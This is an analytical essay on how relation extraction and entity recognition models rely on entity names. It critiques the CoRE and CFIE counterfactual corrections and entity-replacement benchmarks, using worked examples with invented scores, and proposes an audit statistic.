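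These figures show how often two answers match, not how often they are correct. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu et al., 2025) makes a stronger claim, citing the same study as showing that names alone are enough to predict over half of the examples in TACRED correctly. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi et al., 2023) gives separate evidence for a similar claim, reporting that the names point to the correct relation in more than 70% of the examples in TACRED and two relabelled versions of it.

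A match also doesn't show that the name produced the answer. The context may support the same relation, and the entity types narrow the choice a great deal. If one entity is a person and the other is a job title, "title" is the obvious guess whoever the person is. To separate the name's effect from that of the types, an auditor could substitute other names of the same types and count how often the answer stays the same.

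In some sentences, the names do seem to cause the error. One TACRED sentence describes a woman called Bibi who refused to convert to Islam. IRE predicted that Islam was her religion, and it made the same prediction when given only "Bibi" and "Islam".

### Subtracting one term for the names and one for the labels

Wang, Chen and colleagues call their correction CoRE. It starts from a causal graph in which the text determines which entities are present, and the text and the entities together determine the prediction. Let $s_{\text{full}}$ be the model's scores for the full sentence, $s_{\text{names}}$ its scores when only the names are visible, and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ its scores when everything is hidden. The corrected scores are

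$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s_{\text{full}} - \lambda_1 s_{\text{names}} - \lambda_2 s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The second term estimates what the names contribute. The third term estimates the model's general preference for some labels over others. This third term doesn't depend on the sentence, so it raises or lowers each label's score by a fixed amount.

The paper mentions "Duke University" as a name that suggests a school someone attended, even when it appears next to "work at". The scores here for the sentence "Lee works at Duke University" are invented.

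| | School attended | Employer | No relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Names only | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Everything hidden | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Corrected, with both weights at 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

The correction changes the answer from school to employer. A different sentence, "Lee left Duke University in 1998", could describe a student or an employee. Suppose its full scores are 2.4, 1.6 and 1.5. With both weights at 0.5, the model still answers "school attended", which is a reasonable default. Raising $\lambda_1$ to 1 changes this answer to "employer" too. The weight therefore determines whether the correction removes only a misleading use of the name or a legitimate one as well.

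### What the two weights do to "Gardens"

The earlier breakdown of a name's log odds shows what the weights mean. Suppose that the scores are log probabilities, and that the name and the context give independent evidence about the label. For any two labels, the log odds are then the sum of the label skew $L$, the name's own factor $N$ and the evidence from the context $C$. The names-only run gives $L + N$, and the run with everything hidden gives $L$. After the correction, what remains is

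$$(1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)L + (1 - \lambda_1)N + C$$

For "Gardens" as a location rather than an organisation, $L$ is −2.15 and $N$ is 4.02. In a sentence about a company, the context might contribute −1.5.

| $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | What remains | Log odds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Everything | 0.37 | Location (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | Context only | −1.50 | Organisation |
| 1 | 1 | Context, with the label skew reversed | 0.65 | Location (wrong) |
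| 1 | −1 | Context and label skew | −3.65 | Organisation |

The names-only scores include the label skew, so subtracting them already removes it. Subtracting the label term as well removes the skew twice, which favours the rarer label and brings the error back. The label term's weight, $\lambda_2$, would have to be negative to remove the name's influence while keeping the ordinary preference for common labels.

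Wang, Chen and colleagues searched between −2 and 2 for the pair of weights that gave the best F1 on validation data. Depending on the weights, the same formula can therefore correct for names, correct for rare labels, or strengthen the names' influence if $\lambda_1$ is negative. An auditor needs to know the weights to tell which effect the formula has on a given model. Real scores also won't follow the formula exactly, since names and context interact inside the network.

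### CoRE on ordinary and selected sentences

On the full TACRED test set, CoRE raised the macro F1 of IRE from 63.1 to 64.4 and that of LUKE, an encoder pretrained to represent entities as well as words, from 58.8 to 61.7. LUKE reached 59.5 when CoRE's name term was removed and 60.8 when its label term was removed, so the name term seems to matter more. CoRE also uses entity types to rule out some relations, and these comparisons do not isolate the effect of that step.

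The gains are far larger on a "challenging" subset of the same test, where LUKE rises from 51.9 to 69.3 and IRE from 56.4 to 73.6. But this subset contains only sentences for which the names-only answer is wrong. CoRE lowers the score of the names-only answer, so on this subset it always lowers the score of a wrong answer. With CoRE, both models score higher on this subset than on the full test set, even though it is meant to be harder.

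He and colleagues point out a second problem with the subset. It has a much smaller share of sentences with no relation than the original data, so a model can score higher just by predicting a relation more often.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also measured how far the predictions for each name were from an even spread over all relations. CoRE reduced this distance for IRE on TACRED from 61.2 to 57.3, and they interpret the reduction as fairer treatment of names. But a model that guessed at random would have a distance close to zero, and accurate predictions should be uneven for a company whose name mostly occurs in sentences about its headquarters.

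### Giving relation extractors new names

Replacing the names in test sentences avoids selecting sentences by the prediction made from the names alone. Wang, Hooi and colleagues replaced person and organisation names in TACRED's test sentences with new ones of the same type from Wikipedia. They first removed sentences with wrongly marked entities, more than 10% of the test set. LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0, a 38% drop (the paper prints 44%).

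Their procedure searches for names that cause errors. It replaces the names in every sentence that the model still gets right, checks the answers and repeats this up to 200 times. If each new pair of names had only a 1% chance of causing an error, 87% of the initially correct answers would be wrong after 200 rounds. The score of 45.0 therefore reflects the model's performance with some of the worst names available, and ordinary new names would lower the score less.

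Some of the failures are still clear errors. In a sentence about a pilot described as "the son of Israel's first astronaut", LUKE correctly identified the parent-child relation when the original names were used. With the names Aaron Morgan and Ángel Guillermo Heredia Hernández, it found no relation, even though "the son of" states it explicitly.

LUKE scored 61.7 on the replaced names with CoRE, but it scored 61.2 without CoRE when its input included the entity types, so type information may explain most of the gain. Type information is a weaker explanation for IRE's rise from 49.3 to 64.2 with CoRE, because IRE already receives the types. The comparison may also favour CoRE if the search for damaging names used the uncorrected models' answers.

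DREB, a test built by He and colleagues, replaces names with others of the same type from Wikidata and leaves the proportions of the relations unchanged. They used a model trained only on names to help choose replacements that gave little hint of the relation, and GPT-2 to help choose the most natural sentence. CoRE's gain nearly disappeared on DREB.

| F1 of LUKE on TACRED | Original names | New names | New names, with CoRE |
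|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hooi and colleagues | 72.7 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| He and colleagues | 70.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 |

For IRE, CoRE's gain shrank from 14.9 points to 4.1. The tests differ in several ways, so the unchanged proportions may not fully explain the drop.

Changing the training did much more on DREB. He and colleagues' own method, MixDebias, makes a copy of each training sentence with other names of the same type and penalises the model when its predictions $P$ and $P'$ for the two versions differ:

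$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P') + D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, P)\right]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With the full method, LUKE scored 62.4 on the new names and 69.9 on the original ones. With the rest of the method but no penalty, it scored 45.8 on the new names. MixDebias has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of change that the test makes, although it takes its substitute names from the training data rather than Wikidata.

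In a third replacement test, scores fell much less. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, report that with new names, a large version of LUKE fell from 71.1 to 63.8 on TACRED, and RoBERTa-large from 70.8 to 61.5. On a financial dataset, LUKE lost less than two points. They say they followed the procedure of Wang, Hooi and colleagues, so the reason for the smaller drop is unclear, though fewer rounds of replacement could explain it.

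The same study gives a reason to subtract or blur a name's contribution rather than delete the name. Training with masked names lowered LUKE's score to 63.6 on the original TACRED names and to 61.7 on new names. When Mensah and colleagues instead added random variation to the name vectors during training, the score was 70.4 on the original names and 66.5 on new ones.

Language models that work from examples in a prompt have the same weakness to some degree. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse at extracting relations from whole documents when the entity names were changed.

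### Masking along the dependency tree

Nan and colleagues published their counterfactual method, CFIE, a year before CoRE and applied it to all three tasks. Their causal graph has four kinds of variable:

- $S$ is the encoder's representation of the sentence.
- $X$ is the representation of the name, trigger or relation, which depends on $S$.
- $Z$ stands for added features, such as part-of-speech tags and entity tags.
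- $Y$ is the set of label scores, which depends on $S$, $X$ and $Z$.

In the simpler of two versions, each of the last three contributes a separate amount to the scores, where $H$ is a representation and $W$ holds the weights for it:

$$Y_x = W_S H_S + W_X H_X + W_Z H_Z$$

Training adds a separate loss for each contribution, so that no single one dominates. The correction then takes five steps:

1. Calculate the ordinary scores $Y_x$.
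2. Parse the sentence into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.
3. Mask either the name itself or the words one link away from it, and run the encoder again to get a new representation $H_{x^*}$.
4. Recalculate the scores with $H_{x^*}$ in place of $H_X$, leaving $S$ and $Z$ as they were, and subtract these counterfactual scores $Y_{x^*}$ from the ordinary ones.
5. Add back the contribution of the new representation.

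With weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the last two steps, the result is

$$Y_x - \alpha Y_{x^*} + \beta W_X H_{x^*}$$

The two options in the third step have opposite effects. If the program masks the neighbouring words, the counterfactual scores mostly reflect the name, and subtracting them weakens its influence, as in CoRE. If it masks the name, the scores reflect the context, and subtracting them gives the name more influence. Wang, Chen and colleagues interpret CFIE as masking the name and describe it as strengthening the effect of entities. In their tests, CFIE raised LUKE's score on the challenging sentences only from 51.9 to 52.1, which fits that interpretation.

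### "The program was killed"

Nan and colleagues explain the method with this sentence and two event labels, "Life:Die" and "SW:Quit". They report 511 training examples of "killed" with the first label and 19 with the second, and present the example as coming from ACE2005. But ACE2005 has no "SW:Quit" label. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005) list eight event types and 33 subtypes, and none covers a computer program that stops running. An annotator who followed them would probably give "killed" no event label here. The sentence illustrates the method, but the counts aren't evidence about ACE2005.

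In the tree for this sentence, "program" is one link from "killed". The scores in the table are invented for the case where the program masks this word.

| | Die | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of $S$ and $Z$ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of $X$, full sentence | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary score | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Contribution of $X$, "program" masked | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual score | 2.9 | 1.0 |
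| Difference ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Final score with $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Final score with $\beta = 1.2$ | 2.38 | 1.88 |

The ordinary score is higher for Die than for Quit. Masking "program" barely changes the score for Die but removes most of the support for Quit, so subtracting the masked scores from the ordinary ones ranks Quit first. Quit still ranks first after adding half of the trigger's own contribution, but adding 1.2 times as much ranks Die first again.

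The last row matters because 1.2 is the value of $\beta$ at which Nan and colleagues report the best F1 on ATIS, the flight enquiries. They set $\alpha$ to 1 for entity recognition and event detection. The contributions of $S$ and $Z$ then cancel, and the whole formula reduces to

$$W_X\left[H_X - (1-\beta)H_{x^*}\right]$$

At $\beta = 1$, the masked copy disappears, leaving only the ordinary contribution of $X$. At $\beta = 1.2$, the method adds a fifth of the masked copy and subtracts nothing from $X$, so its effect comes mainly from dropping the direct contributions of $S$ and $Z$. This holds for the additive version but not for the second version, which multiplies the parts.

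For relation extraction, the method uses $\alpha = 0$, so it subtracts nothing. It still reached a macro F1 of 68.6 on the rarest relations in NYT24, compared with 57.1 for SGG-TDE, an earlier method from image research that subtracts without adding anything back. Subtracting a counterfactual prediction therefore can't explain the best relation scores.

The authors also found that F1 falls sharply on the entity and event datasets when $\beta$ is zero, which they take as evidence that the entity itself matters. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) describes another way to keep the useful part of a cue, in a toxic language classifier. The method subtracts only a misleading word's direct effect on the label and keeps its effect through the meaning of the sentence.

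### Scores on rare labels

The table gives results for labels with few training examples. The first four rows compare BERT alone with CFIE built on BERT, and the last row compares a BiLSTM with CFIE, both using GloVe vectors.

| | Mean recall, baseline | Mean recall, CFIE | Macro F1, baseline | Macro F1, CFIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| ATIS | 60.7 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
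| ACE2005 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 48.9 | 63.2 |
| MAVEN | 61.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| OntoNotes 5.0, GloVe | 67.5 | 76.7 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

In the GloVe row, recall rises by more than nine points while macro F1 falls by one. The model must be finding more of the rare names but also assigning rare labels wrongly more often. Treating the averages as one label's scores gives a drop in precision from about 72 to about 63. A general shift towards rare labels would produce this pattern without any change in how the model uses names.

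For BERT, however, the same rough calculation implies that precision rises along with recall, from about 75 to 78 on OntoNotes and from about 50 to 65 on ACE2005. A shift towards rare labels would normally raise recall but lower precision, so it is a less convincing explanation of these gains.

The gain could have other causes, though. CFIE's network receives entity tags, part-of-speech tags and dependency trees, and Nan and colleagues found that removing the entity tags clearly lowered its event detection scores, especially on rare types. If plain BERT didn't have this information, part of the 14-point gain on ACE2005 comes from the extra input. On that dataset, macro F1 also rose by 9 points for labels with a medium number of examples and by 4 for the most common ones, so the method also helps labels that aren't rare. On MAVEN, which has more examples of its rare types, the gain was under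 one point.

The fairest comparison would be to score one trained CFIE network with the ordinary $Y_x$ and then with the corrected formula, so that only the correction differs.

### Is the subtracted amount a causal effect?

Nan and colleagues present the difference between the two predictions as the main causal effect, free of spurious correlations. The difference is causal in the limited sense that the program changes the input and measures the resulting change in the network's scores.

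The stronger claim depends on the graph, which the authors drew from prior knowledge. The graph describes how their network calculates a score, but doesn't establish which words determine the correct label. The difference for "The program was killed" shows that "program" affects the model's choice between Die and Quit, but whether it should depends on English and the labelling rules. The estimate also depends on how the model processes mask tokens, and its output can be odd if its training inputs rarely contained so many of them.

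Tuning the weights weakens the claim further. Nan and colleagues tune theirs on development data, and their published code comes with instructions to try several values and keep the best. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), which applies a similar subtraction to models that process images and text, also chooses the weights that maximise F1 on validation data. Such data usually has the same skew as the training data, and names that go against their usual label make up only a percent or two of it. A weight that helps with the rest can therefore raise F1 even if it produces the wrong label for a sentence in which "Gardens" is a company.

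The paper's case study has the same limitation. In its OntoNotes example, the baseline labelled "chinese" a nationality with a probability of 72.4%, while CFIE labelled it a language with 35.2%. As calculated earlier, the rarity of the language label accounts for most of the preference for nationality, so a small bonus for rare labels could have produced the same correction.

### A test that separates the explanations

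Changing the names in sentences whose context determines the label would show whether a correction reduces reliance on names or only makes rare labels more likely. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses sentences for which the prediction should stay the same whichever entity they mention.

For each sentence $c$, the auditor would insert a name $n$ whose usual training label is wrong there, and a similar name $n'$ that the model never saw in training. With $z_a$ and $z_b$ as the scores for the wrong and the right label, the extra pull of the first name is

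$$D = \left[z_a(n, c) - z_b(n, c)\right] - \left[z_a(n', c) - z_b(n', c)\right]$$

A correction that raises or lowers a label's score by the same amount in every sentence cancels out of $D$. For example, in "reported a loss for the third quarter", the location score minus the organisation score might be 0.4 with "Gardens" and −1.6 with "Orchards", so $D$ is 2.0. Lowering every location score by 0.5 corrects the answer for "Gardens", but the differences become −0.1 and −2.1, and $D$ is still 2.0. If subtracting the name's effect instead gives −1.2 and −1.7, $D$ falls to 0.5, and the model depends less on the name.

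The auditor would compare one trained network's ordinary scores with two corrected versions, one using the full method and the other using only a fixed adjustment for each label. Both corrections would be tuned on the same development data. If the fixed adjustments correct as many errors as the full method, and $D$ barely changes under the full method, the gains come from label frequency. Because CFIE can change the overall size of the scores, the auditor should divide $D$ by the change that a different context produces.

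The test sentences should include both names like "Gardens" and names like "Chinese", because a bonus for rare labels, like class weights, would affect the two in opposite ways. The test should also include sentences such as "James won the league", because a correction that makes the model ignore "James" would also reduce $D$.
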